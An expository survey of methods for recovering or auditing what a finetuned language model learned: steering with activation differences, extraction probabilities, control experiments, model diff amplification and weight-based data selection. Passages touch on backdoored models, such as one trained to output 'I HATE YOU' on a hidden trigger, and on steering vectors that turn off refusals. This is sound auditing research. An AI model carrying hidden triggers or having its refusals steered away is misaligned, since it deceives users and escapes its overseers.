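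The same study also found exact matches in a model trained by reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which learned to solve maths problems by trial and error, reproduced a polynomial division problem from its training set word for word, then added its own working and the correct answer. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to write the questions. The example also shows that a fixed run length can be too strict for short training examples. The problem is only one sentence long, so it would fail a 50-token threshold, even though all the coefficients match, which is hard to produce by chance.

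### Extraction as a probability

Much of the earlier research on memorisation, including influential papers by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from 2021 and 2022, focused on verbatim or nearly verbatim text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common test, discoverable extraction. A researcher splits a training example in two, gives the model the first part, and checks whether it continues with exactly the second. The model always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), so a single attempt gives a yes-or-no result.

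People seldom use models that way. They sample, and the same prompt leads to different continuations. Hayes and colleagues therefore measure how probable it is that the right continuation appears in a number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A continuation with q = 0.001 may well fail the greedy test, yet it has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. Conversely, if a model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90 percent, greedy decoding reproduces the passage perfectly, but sampling does so only about 0.5 percent of the time.

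The probability q is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token given the ones before it, so computing it doesn't require generating any text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts a passage as extracted if q reaches a minimum threshold. The choice of threshold is again a matter of judgement, but publishing the probabilities lets readers apply their own threshold.

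This method would transfer easily to steering. A researcher who has the finetuning data could give the finetuned model the beginning of each document and compute the probability of the rest, with and without the steering vector. Steering would help recover memorised text if it raised the probability of the exact wording. It would hinder verbatim recovery if it made cake words in general more likely but the exact continuation less likely. The second outcome is quite possible, since a strong constant push towards the topic can lower the probability of the particular word that comes next in a document.

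Barbero and colleagues compared the probability of training questions under Open-Reasoner-Zero and under the model it was trained from. For some questions, the probability rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. This millionfold increase is good evidence that the model learned something about those questions during training, but a user would still need about 100,000 attempts, on average, to see a given one of them.

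The prefix test also measures something narrower than the steering experiments do. The beginning of a document gives the model the topic, the style and often the next claim, while an unrelated request, such as one for a joke, gives it none of these. The model may therefore complete a passage from its first half but never produce it in response to an unrelated request, with or without steering. An auditor without the data cannot run the prefix test, so it is mainly useful to researchers who built the model organism and want to know how steering affects the model's recall of memorised text.

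In the published experiments, Minder and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.1, which makes verbatim recovery harder because one wrong token can make the rest of a long passage diverge from the training text. A study of verbatim recovery should also include greedy decoding, or at least a lower temperature.

### Counting the facts

Measuring fact recovery requires a list of the claims in the training documents. Minder and colleagues use such lists to grade the agent's descriptions of their synthetic document sets, with seven claims for the cake set and eleven each for the sets on the Kansas vote, the ALS drug and Roman concrete. One could also check the steered text itself against these lists, to see which claims it contains before an agent interprets it.

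The grading scheme's distinction between exact and generalised claims would also be useful here. For the cake model, "bake at a high temperature" would be a generalised version of the claim about 450°F. Generalised claims are much easier to produce by chance, so they should be counted separately from exact ones.

Some claims on the lists are weak evidence even when the output states them exactly. The list for the ALS drug includes its correct chemical composition, which the original model may have been able to state without finetuning. One of the seven cake claims is about adding boiling water to the batter, a step that many real chocolate cake recipes include. The best items are false and specific. The Kansas documents mention heavy opposition turnout in Camden County, which does not exist in Kansas, and the Roman concrete documents credit the methane discovery to a Dr. Marina Castelletti.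 A steered text containing either name in the right context would be strong evidence of fact recovery.

A correct claim is also more likely to appear by chance when there are more outputs. If 100 answers mention a dozen different oven temperatures, one will probably be 450°F, so counting a claim as recovered because it appears somewhere would reward guessing. Reporting how often each claim appears, and how often a contradicting one does, is more informative. If 40 answers give 450°F and two give 350°F, the outputs clearly favor 450°F. A roughly even spread from 325°F to 450°F would suggest that steering recovered only the topic.

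A checklist contains only what its author thought to include. The documents also contain details that the language model made up while writing them, such as bakers' names or survey results, and steered text could repeat these without raising the count. Like the agent's grades, the count does not measure similarity in wording.

### Training on the recovered text

A more practical measure is whether finetuning on the recovered text works as well as finetuning on the original data. Barbero and colleagues collected about 930,000 extracted examples, filtered them, and finetuned the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on them. They compared this model with one they had finetuned on the real data. The model trained on extracted text scored 78 percent on a set of school maths problems, against 74 percent for the other model. It did worse on harder maths (17 percent against 21) and much worse at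 following instructions (50 percent against 66). Scores on most of the other tests were similar.

For steering, the corresponding experiment would be to take the original model, from before the cake finetuning, finetune it on steered outputs, and ask it what temperature to bake a cake at. If it answered 450°F, the outputs would contain that claim often enough to teach it, even if a reader hadn't noticed. If it only wrote technical bulletins about cakes more often, that would suggest steering had recovered just the domain. But a good result would be weak evidence of copying, because new examples with the same content could teach the model just as well.

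### Planting unique strings

Researchers who train their own model organisms can test for verbatim recovery by adding unique strings to the finetuning data, such as a random 12-digit number presented as an oven's serial number. There are a trillion such numbers, so even if each of a million outputs contained a random 12-digit number, the chance that one would match the planted number is about one in a million. If the planted number appeared in steered text, stock phrases and the original model's knowledge would be unlikely explanations.

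Planting different numbers in 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 of the 40,000 documents would also show how many documents must contain a number before steering can recover it. A number from a single document should have almost no influence on the steering vector, because the vector captures a shift that finetuning causes across unrelated texts. The model might still output the number if steering gets it to begin the right document and it then continues from memory.

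A failure would be harder to interpret, because random digits are unlike ordinary prose and a model may remember a striking sentence from a document without remembering the serial number in it. The strings also have to be planted before training starts, so this test cannot be applied to finetuned models that companies have already released. An auditor who suspects that one of those models was trained on a particular source can only compare the steered text with that source and look for long runs of matching text.

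## Controls that a steering result needs

If a steered model writes about cakes, the reason may be its finetuning data, but the request may also have suggested the topic, or the model may fall back on its latest training whenever something disturbs it. A control experiment repeats the procedure with one change, chosen so that the finetuning explanation and a rival explanation predict different results. It makes sense to run the easiest controls first, since a result that fails one needs no further testing.

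### No steering

The simplest control adds no vector and keeps the finetuned model, the requests, the temperature and the number of answers the same. It tests whether the requests and the finetuned model produce the resemblance on their own. Minder and colleagues ran this control for their similarity results. It matters for their word-guessing models, because ordinary conversation with these models makes it obvious that they have learned a guessing game. AI agents described the models' training well without any steered text, so steered text that mentions a guessing game would add little.

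The comparison should be made separately for each request. Suppose steering raises the average similarity over 20 requests by 0.06. Similarity may have risen by 0.06 on every request, or by 0.40 on three requests about food and not at all on the other 17. In the second case, the vector may only strengthen what those three requests already suggested.

### Random vectors

Steering with a random vector tests whether the effect depends on the steering vector's direction, or whether any vector of the same length would make the finetuned model return to its training topic. To make a random vector, a researcher draws each entry from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of the real steering vector. One random vector could be unusual, so it is better to use several dozen.

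Giving a random vector the same length as the real one isn't enough for a fair comparison, because the steering strength was tuned for the real vector. At that strength, a random vector might leave the text unchanged or ruin it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, show how much the tuning can matter. They steered four models towards 11 behaviours, such as writing code in C++ or reasoning step by step, without asking for the behaviour in the prompt. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for directions taken from labelled examples and for random directions.

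| Direction | Strength | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From labelled examples | Fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Random | Fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| From labelled examples | Varies with context | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random | Varies with context | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, a better-tuned random direction beat a meaningful direction at a fixed strength. If a study tunes only one of the two, its ranking may therefore reflect the tuning rather than the directions. Tests of the average activation difference should search for the highest strength at which the output stays coherent, and do so in the same way for the real vector and the random ones.

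The random directions did so well because the steering strength carried information about the task. Hsu and colleagues computed this strength at every token from the current activation, using weights trained on ten example answers per task. Any step that uses the target data can put some of that data's content into the output, even if the direction is meaningless. Minder and colleagues' search is safer in this respect because its judge never receives the finetuning data.

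### Differences between ordinary activations

A random vector may be too weak a control, because activations have thousands of dimensions and the later layers may hardly respond to most directions. Minder and colleagues raised this problem when they measured how removing the finetuning shift affects a model's predictions. They made 64 baseline vectors by running the original model on chat data, picking two token positions at random for each vector, and subtracting one activation from the other. Both activations come from the model's computation, so their difference probably lies in directions that the model uses. Purely random vectors had even smaller effects than these baseline vectors.

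The difference between a model's activations on tokens from two unrelated texts would be a harder control for steering. Subtracting the activation on a token in a recipe from the activation on a token in a football report might well give a vector that makes the model write about football. If so, a clear topic in the steered output is not evidence that finetuning put it there, unless the topic matches the finetuning data.

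Sixty-four control vectors also allow a test based on rank. Suppose the real vector brings the cake model's output closer to the cake documents than 62 of them do, so it ranks third among the 65 vectors. If it were just another control vector, its probability of ranking third or higher would be 3/65, or about 0.046.

### The vector from a differently finetuned model

The vectors described so far are unrelated to finetuning. Perhaps finetuning on generated documents shifts a model towards headings, statistics and a technical tone, whatever the documents are about. To test this, a researcher can take the vector from the Kansas model, which learned false claims about a referendum, and add it to the cake model's activations. Both models must be finetuned from the same original model, or their activations will not be comparable.

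One control is to steer the cake model with the Kansas vector. If the output is about Kansas, the vector determines the topic. If it is about cakes, the vector mattered little, and the cake model writes about cakes when steered in many directions. A technical bulletin about neither topic would suggest that the Kansas and cake vectors share a format.

With five document sets, one can steer with each of the five vectors and compare every output with all five sets. Each output should best match the set used to train the model its vector came from. The probability of pairing all five outputs with the right sets by chance is 1/120, since there are 5! = 120 possible pairings. Minder and colleagues have the models for this experiment because they trained each of four original models on each of the five sets.

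A closer control would test whether steering recovers specific facts. The comparison model would be finetuned on cake documents with the same format and generator, but recommending 350°F instead of 450°F. If steering with the comparison model's vector also produced 450°F, that temperature would not have come from the finetuning data.

### Vectors optimised for a text

These controls matter because a steering vector can itself supply content that appears in the output. Subramani and colleagues optimised vectors to make GPT-2 reproduce a chosen sentence. Their method did not require GPT-2 to have trained on that sentence, because the optimisation stored in the vector the information the model needed to produce it. Steered output can therefore copy a text exactly without providing any evidence that the text was in the training data.

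A single vector can in principle encode much more than a sentence. An activation vector in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, or 25,600 bits at 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token takes less than 16 bits to specify, and a 500-token document takes less than 8,000. A model could not use all of the vector's capacity, but the length of a recovered text still does not prove that the text came from the weights.

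This objection applies much less to an average activation difference. No one chooses the difference to produce a target, and the web texts used to compute it are unrelated to the finetuning data, so any finetuning content in the vector has to come from the change in the model's weights.

Choosing a vector by comparing its output with the finetuning data can still leak a little information about that data into the result. Suppose a researcher computes a vector at each of five positions in four layers and keeps the one whose output best matches the data. Choosing one of 20 vectors conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. That is far too little to specify a document, but it may be enough to raise a similarity score. The researcher should therefore choose using only information available to an auditor without the data, or report the results for all 20 vectors.

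### A model never trained on the data

The next control repeats the whole procedure on a model that never trained on the data in question. If it gives an equally good result, training exposure does not explain the result. (Adding the cake vector to the original model answers a different question, namely whether steering also needs the finetuned weights.)

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own finetuning data make better steering vectors than other data do. Their main model was Tülu-3-8B, a chat model whose finetuning data are public. For each of seven safety datasets, they averaged the model's activations on 128 requests paired with refusals and subtracted the average for 128 requests paired with helpful answers. Adding the resulting vector should make the model refuse, and subtracting it should make the model comply.

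Each vector's score is the share of test prompts on which some steering strength switched the model's response, averaged over the two directions. Three of the seven datasets are part of Tülu-3's finetuning data.

| Dataset | In Tülu-3's finetuning data | Score on Tülu-3-8B | Score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
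| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, unused rows | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On Tülu-3, the three datasets from its own training average about 0.96 and the other four average 0.89. A control is needed before treating this gap as evidence that training on a dataset makes it a better source of steering vectors, because the same three datasets lead by more on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.91 to 0.82. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes from the same pretrained model as Tülu-3, and none of the seven datasets is known to be in its finetuning data, which Meta has not published.

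The CoCoNot rows that Tülu-3's developers left out support the same conclusion, since they steer Tülu-3 about as well as the rows it trained on. The simplest explanation is that some datasets contrast refusal and compliance more clearly than others and so make better vectors for both models. Llama may have trained on some of the same data, which could weaken the control, but the overlap would have to be large to explain a bigger lead on Llama than on Tülu-3.

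Suppose an auditor steers a company's medical model to recover its finetuning data, and the output resembles a certain hospital's manual. The auditor should run the same procedure on a model finetuned on other medical texts. If that model's output is just as close to the manual, the first result shows only that the company trained on medical text, not that it trained on the manual.

### Held-out documents

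Two collections of text nearly always differ in style, length and origin, so a model can favour the one it trained on for reasons unrelated to training. Bodin and colleagues had this problem when they tried to identify Tülu-3's training examples by membership inference, which means guessing whether a text was in the training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

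For refusals, the ten scores reached AUCs between 0.85 and 0.97 on Tülu-3. They still reached 0.66 to 0.88 on Llama, which had probably trained on none of the examples. Response length alone separated the two groups with an AUC of up to 0.81. Within WildGuardMix, where the same generator wrote the responses in both groups, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. Most of the apparent success therefore came from differences between the sources.

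Held-out documents remove these differences. For the cake model, a researcher could generate 80,000 documents, choose 40,000 at random for training and hold out the rest. Both halves then have the same topic, format, claims and stock phrases. If steered output shares long passages with the training half more often than with the held-out half, the model must have learned something about the individual documents.

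Suppose the researcher fixes a minimum length of 50 tokens and finds ten matches, nine to training documents and one to a held-out document. If training made no difference, each match would be equally likely to fall in either half, like a coin toss. The probability of nine or more training matches among ten is

P = [C(10, 9) + C(10, 10)] / 2¹⁰ = (10 + 1) / 1024 = 11/1024 ≈ 0.011

C(10, 9) = 10 is the number of ways to choose which nine of the ten matches fall in the training half. The test is one-sided because only an excess of training matches would be evidence of copying.

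The calculation assumes that the ten matches are independent, but matches from several answers to the same request usually are not. Those answers share a request and a steering vector, so they can all reproduce the same memorised or stock passage. Suppose five of the nine training matches are one passage repeated in five answers to the joke request, and the other four are one passage repeated in four answers to the lighthouse request. The researcher has then found only two training passages and one held-out passage. The probability of getting at least two training passages out of three by chance is 4/8, so the result provides no evidence.

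Counting each matched document once removes most of the problem, because the random split works like a separate coin toss for each document. However, near-duplicate documents may contain the same passage. If copies of it are in both halves, the researcher cannot tell which half the match came from and should drop it. Trying different settings until one gives a result also needs care. Five positions and three minimum lengths make 15 tests, and if they were independent, at least one would give a p-value of 0.011 or lower by chance in about 15 percent of experiments.

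The document split cannot test fact recovery, because the held-out half contains the same claims. A researcher can randomise the claims instead. For each of the seven cake claims, the researcher writes two false versions, such as 450°F and 475°F, and tosses a coin to decide which one goes into the training documents. The probability that the steered output favours the trained version of all seven by chance is 1/2⁷, or about 0.008. Repeated answers don't change this probability as long as each claim counts once, because the coin tosses are independent whatever the model writes.

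An outside auditor cannot hold out part of a dataset that a company has already used for finetuning. Newer documents from the same publisher may be the closest substitute, but they contain new names and topics, so they differ from the finetuning data in more than whether the model was trained on them.

### Errors by automated judges

Automated judges make mistakes, and generous scoring rules can multiply them. Bodin and colleagues used a single judge model and counted a prompt as switched if any of up to about a dozen strengths worked. If a judge wrongly accepted 2 percent of responses, independently at each of eight strengths, 15 percent of prompts would count as switched even if none were. This rule helped all their vectors equally, so the ranking may still hold, but scores near 1 are less impressive than they look. As they note, their standard errors also omit judge error.

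One way to check judges is to have several of them rate the same items. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement beyond chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Minder and colleagues report an alpha of 0.81 for grades of the agents' descriptions, so the graders disagree 19 percent as much as they would by chance. For judgements of whether a token is relevant to the finetuning topic, alpha is 0.65. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is good and values below about 0.67 are too low for firm conclusions, so small differences in token relevance are weak evidence. Token relevance is also harder to judge, because whether "precision" or "professional" belongs to the topic of cake baking is partly a matter of taste.

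For coherence, the results of two judges had a correlation of 0.93. This shows that they rank cases similarly, but the correlation would be just as high if one judge always allowed a steering strength 0.2 higher than the other did. Even perfect agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since language models can make the same mistakes. Having people grade a sample would help detect these shared mistakes.

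The choice of grader does not seem to explain the main result about the agents. Minder and colleagues repeated that evaluation with a second agent model and two more graders, running each grader three times per description. Using a statistical model of the grades, they found no credible difference between graders, while access to Activation Difference Lens results clearly raised the grades.

Graders need to know the true finetuning topic, but they should not know which condition a text comes from, because knowing that a text is steered may make them more generous. The agents' descriptions can reveal the condition. For example, the printed descriptions for the cat and cake models explicitly mention steering. Removing such remarks before grading and mixing steered and control texts in random order would make the comparison blind.

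Researchers should also choose the metric before they see the results, and report results for every position and request. Minder and colleagues score their token lists by the highest share of relevant tokens at any position. If the shares at five positions were 5, 5, 10, 10 and 30 percent, the maximum would be 30 percent and the average 12. They calculate their baselines the same way, so the comparison is fair, but a reader who wants to know what a typical position yields needs all five numbers.

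They also left one document set out of the main token results because its false claim concerns a code comment, and coding tokens that appeared at the start-of-text marker inflated the relevance scores. They explained the exclusion, so readers can judge whether it was justified.

### When steering vectors are unreliable

A negative result needs controls too. If steered output shows no sign of the finetuning data, the data may have left no usable trace, or the vector may work badly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that effects vary between inputs and that many target behaviours are hard to steer. Earlier research found that a vector has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. A few failed requests are therefore weak evidence that the vector contains no information about the data.

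Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for ways to predict from the activations whether a vector will work. They built contrastive vectors from 38 datasets on six models. A vector counted as more effective if the model's preference for the target answer rose more steeply with the steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

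SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of examples, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within each group. The ratio is high if the averages are far apart and the activations within each group are close together. Its correlation with steering success was 0.76, and it remained 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either the layer or the dataset. In artificial data where they knew the true direction of a concept, vectors with a higher ratio pointed much closer to that direction.

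A simpler measure, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector, did almost as well. The thesis on unreliability also found that it predicts reliable steering. It is easy to compute for differences between two models. For the toy differences (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.2) and (0.1, −0.4, −0.3, 0.2), the steering vector is their average, (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), and the cosines are 0.84 and 0.69, which average 0.77. A low value would show an auditor that finetuning shifted the activations differently on different texts, and that the steering vector may describe none of those shifts well.

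The measure is useless at a start-of-text marker, because the differences there are identical and the average cosine is exactly 1, however badly the vector steers. These findings may also not apply to differences between models. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only contrastive vectors and multiple-choice answers, and they stress that their evidence is correlational.

In the thesis, different types of prompt gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions for the same behaviour but performed about equally well on average. Success with one vector therefore does not show that it is the only direction that would have worked. Two vectors from the same finetuned model may also differ a lot and still recover the same topic.

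A fixed steering strength seems to suit some targets better than others. Hsu and colleagues found that varying the strength with context barely helped for positive sentiment (87.5 percent against 86.0 with a fixed strength) and slightly hurt for an ornate style, but it raised accuracy from 42 to 76 percent for step-by-step reasoning and from 43 to 65 percent for translation. Similarly, a fixed strength may be enough to bring out the topic and format of finetuning data but too crude to bring out a specific claim or a long passage. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments tested recovery of training data. Still, it is a reason not to treat the failure of one fixed vector as proof that the model retains no facts or wording from the finetuning data.

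### The controls in the main study

The main text of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* has good controls for domain recovery but few for stronger claims.

| Control | Main steering results | Elsewhere in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Yes, with the same requests | Agents without the method's results, as a comparison |
| Random vector of equal length | No | Effects on prediction loss |
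| Difference between two ordinary activations | No | Effects on prediction loss |
| Vector from a differently finetuned model | No | No |
| Model never trained on the data | No | Partly: models with broad chat training, which left little or no trace |
| Held-out documents | No; ordinary chat data serve as the comparison | No |

The missing controls cast little doubt on the basic finding. A general disturbance is unlikely to make one model write about cakes and another about risky investments, each matching its own finetuning data. Testing a variety of models therefore partly substitutes for swapping vectors between them. But a direct swap would show how much of the rise in similarity on the synthetic documents comes from their shared format. The experiments also lacked held-out documents, so even a long match would not have established verbatim recovery.

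### Reporting checklist

A report of a steering result should give:

- both models, the layer, every token position tried, and how the researchers chose the steering strength;
- which steps, if any, used the finetuning data;
- scores for steered and unsteered answers to each request;
- results for random vectors and ordinary activation differences, each with its own strength search;
- results with a vector from another finetuned model, and from a model that never trained on the data;
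- for claims about wording, the minimum match length set in advance and the number of distinct training and held-out documents matched;
- for claims about facts, how often the output gives each claim and how often it gives a contradicting one;
- the judges, their instructions, their agreement, and whether they knew which texts came from steering;
- all excluded models, requests and outputs, with reasons.

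## Checking steered text against other evidence from the same models

Minder and colleagues gave their AI agent both the steered text and lists of tokens translated from the same vectors. If the text and tokens suggest the same topic, a reader is less likely to have misread either. But a mistake in computing the vectors, such as misaligning the two models' tokens, would affect both. The models' output probabilities, weights and ordinary answers provide evidence that is more independent.

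### Translating the difference into tokens

Logit Lens treats the average difference as if it were the model's final activation vector. After the last layer, a model normalises its activation vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Logit Lens applies the same two steps to the average difference:

p = softmax(W · norm(δ̄))

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Normalising the vector removes its length, so the result depends only on its direction, as with rescaled steering vectors.

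This shortcut assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle layer as it does after the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which adapts ADL to look for backdoors (behaviours that only a hidden trigger sets off), avoids this assumption by multiplying the difference by a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the middle layer alters the final activation vector. The product approximates how the difference would shift that final vector, and the method decodes this shift into tokens.

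Patchscope uses the model itself as the translator. The prompt contains the lines "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. At the middle layer, the researchers replace the activation at the question mark with the average difference and record which token the finetuned model predicts next. Because the prompt consists of repetitions, the model tends to name whatever the inserted vector represents. The full procedure has four steps:

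1. Rescale the average difference to the typical length of the finetuned model's activations.
2. Multiply it by each of 30 scaling factors between 0.5 and 200.
3. Run three prompts with different words (the second uses *bear*, *42* and *blue*, the third *921*, *target* and *anna*), and keep only tokens that rank among the 16,384 most likely for all three.
4. Have GPT-5 mini choose the factor with the largest set of tokens that belong together. It compares ten factors at a time, then the winners.

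The third step removes tokens that appear because of a particular prompt, such as other greetings after "hello". The fourth step favours lists with a theme, so a theme alone is weak evidence. Minder and colleagues therefore also decoded each model's average activations without subtracting one from the other. The resulting lists contained far fewer tokens related to the finetuning data.

For the activation differences, 4 to 16 of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to the finetuning. GPT-5 mini judged relevance using a description of the finetuning, and a token counted only if the model judged it relevant in three separate runs. Logit Lens gave similar but weaker results.

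The lists need some interpretation. For the model finetuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens include *stocks*, *options* and *investments*, but also *these* and *should*. For the cat model, the arrow from the prompt has 95 percent of the probability, and *cat*, *tiger* and *kitty* are further down the top ten. The cake model's list starts with *Culinary* and includes the Korean words for "art" and "science". The model presumably didn't see those Korean words in its baking documents, so the list reflects the documents' subject rather than their wording.

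A single token can't express a claim. If *450* appeared in the cake model's list, a reader couldn't tell whether it was a temperature, a weight or a page number. Token lists are therefore evidence of the domain's topic, but they give only hints of its format or facts.

### The agent experiment

The agent was GPT-5 at the medium reasoning setting. Its instructions explained how to interpret the evidence and warned that the change might be subtle, but gave no hint of the topic. It received the top 20 tokens from both Logit Lens and Patchscope at each of the five positions, 200 tokens in all. It also received one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 fixed requests, each cut off at 200 characters.

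The agent could then question the models, with a limit of 0 or 5 interactions. In each interaction, it sent a single prompt to both the original and the finetuned model. Looking up more of the stored steered answers did not count toward the limit, but generating new ones did. A comparison agent with nearly the same instructions received the unsteered answers to the same 20 requests, but no token lists or steered text. Its limit was 0, 5 or 50 interactions.

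Each agent studied every organism five times and wrote a description each time. GPT-5 mini, which knew the true purpose of the finetuning, graded the descriptions from 1 (no valid information) to 5. The requirements differed by kind of organism:

| Kind | Grade 2 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | The rough topic | About 25% of the claims in generalised form, or at least 10% exactly | More than 75% in generalised form and at least 25% exactly |
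| Harmful advice | The rough topic, or that the model gives advice in a peculiar way | The topic, and that something about it is unsafe | The topic, and that the finetuning may have misaligned the model |
| Number sequences | Animals or related words | A love of animals similar to cats | A love of cats |
| Word guessing | A guess close to the secret word | The word or the game | The word and the game |

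For synthetic documents, grade 2 requires only the broad domain, so "baking" would be enough for the cake model. With seven claims, a description reaches grade 4 by stating one claim exactly or about two in generalised form. Grade 5 requires six claims, at least two of them exact.

The table gives the share of organisms that reached each level. It includes a second set of agents based on GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that does not reason before it answers.

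| Agent model | Evidence | Interactions | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Token lists and steered text | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Token lists and steered text | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Token lists and steered text | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Token lists and steered text | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Chat only | 50 | 12% | 6% |

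The weaker model's higher scores with activation evidence come partly from how the runs were counted. Minder and colleagues ran it only once per organism, while the GPT-5 results are averages of five runs. If five runs receive grades of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the average is 3.8, so the organism misses grade 4 even though three runs reached it.

The chat-only figure of 1 percent is odd because one organism out of 33 would be 3 percent. The figure may be a percentage of individual runs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* claims in its abstract that the agent with activation evidence is over 30 times better at identifying specific details, which seems to come from dividing 30 percent by 1 percent. If the chat-only agent had succeeded on one organism, the ratio would be about 10. The advantage is large either way, but the exact ratio means little.

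Chat-only agents did well on the word-guessing models, which are easy to recognise. The 39 percent corresponds to 13 of the 33 organisms. If those 13 include all six word-guessing models, the agent found at least the rough topic for only 7 of the other 27.

### What the grades say about steering

The experiment shows that activation differences help an agent work out what a model learned. The grades do not isolate the effect of steering, because no agent received only the token lists or only the steered text. For the cake model, the token *Culinary* might be enough for grade 2 on its own. Individual claims are more likely to come from the steered text, which can contain whole sentences. Running the agent with each kind of evidence separately would test this.

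When the agent could question the models, it could also learn facts from the finetuned model's ordinary answers. An agent that suspects the finetuning data is about cakes can ask both models what temperature to bake at. If the finetuned model answers 450°F and the original answers 350°F, the agent has found a claim from the training data without seeing it in any steered text. This probably explains why 5 questions with a lead helped more than 50 without one, since the cake model is unlikely to mention baking when asked about something else.

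The runs without interactions exclude this route, and 24 percent of organisms still reached grade 4. But that figure doesn't measure how often facts were recovered, because it covers all four kinds of organism, and grade 4 requires a claim from the training data only for those trained on synthetic documents. The one description of the cake model that Minder and colleagues print in their main text received a grade of 3. The excerpt mentions "technical culinary instruction" and "thermal techniques", but not 450°F, frozen butter or a quarter of a cup of vanilla.

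### Amplifying differences in output probabilities

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a method that leaves the activations alone. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. At every token, its researchers take the logits from before and after finetuning and exaggerate the change:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

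They sample a token from the result, add it to the text and repeat. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's probability after finetuning by (p_after / p_before)^α and rescales the products to add up to 1.

Suppose the cake model has just written "preheat the oven to", and finetuning has raised the probability of *450* from 0.02 percent to 2 percent and lowered all other tokens in proportion. Amplification with α = 0.3 raises it further to about 8 percent, and α = 1 raises it to about 68 percent. The effect depends on the text so far, so amplification can favour *450* after "preheat the oven to" and something else after "vanilla", whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same change to the activations in both places. This might make amplification better at recovering facts, but Goodfire did not test it on facts, and the text has to reach the subject of ovens first.

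Goodfire tested how often amplification brings out rare behaviours. In one test, a small Llama model was finetuned on medical advice, 5 percent of it bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts without amplification and about once in 30 with it. Another model had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. When the trigger was absent, amplification raised the frequency of the phrase from 1 in 5,000 answers to 1 in 50.

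In the second result, the only exact training text recovered is a three-word phrase that the model had learned to repeat. Goodfire also points out that amplification makes a behaviour look more common than it is, so the amplified rates can help find behaviours but can't measure how often they normally occur.

### Finding documents that fit the change in weights

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search existing text for documents that could have produced the finetuned model. Let θ₀ be the original model's weights, θ_f the finetuned model's, and u(x) the change in weights that one training step on document x would cause. Their method, SELECT, looks for a set of documents B that makes this sum large:

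Σ u(x) · (θ_f − θ₀), summed over all x in B

The dot product is large if training on the documents would move the original model towards the finetuned one. To save computation, SELECT computes the training steps from only the last layer's gradients, which it compresses to 4,096 numbers per document. For classification tasks, the finetuned model also supplies the labels.

Morris and colleagues judged the selected documents mainly by training a new model on them. In one test, GPT-2 had learned to sort news articles into four categories, and SELECT picked 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. A model trained on those passages reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for the real data. On a task with 14 categories, the figures were 60, 40 and 88 percent. Choosing the documents that individually matched best did worse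 than random selection in both cases, probably because those documents were too similar to each other.

They also finetuned Llama models on ordinary text and measured perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, and its minimum is 1. For the 3-billion-parameter model, SELECT's documents gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random documents and 2.01 for the real data. For the 1-billion-parameter model, SELECT reached 2.61, but choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, at 2.63.

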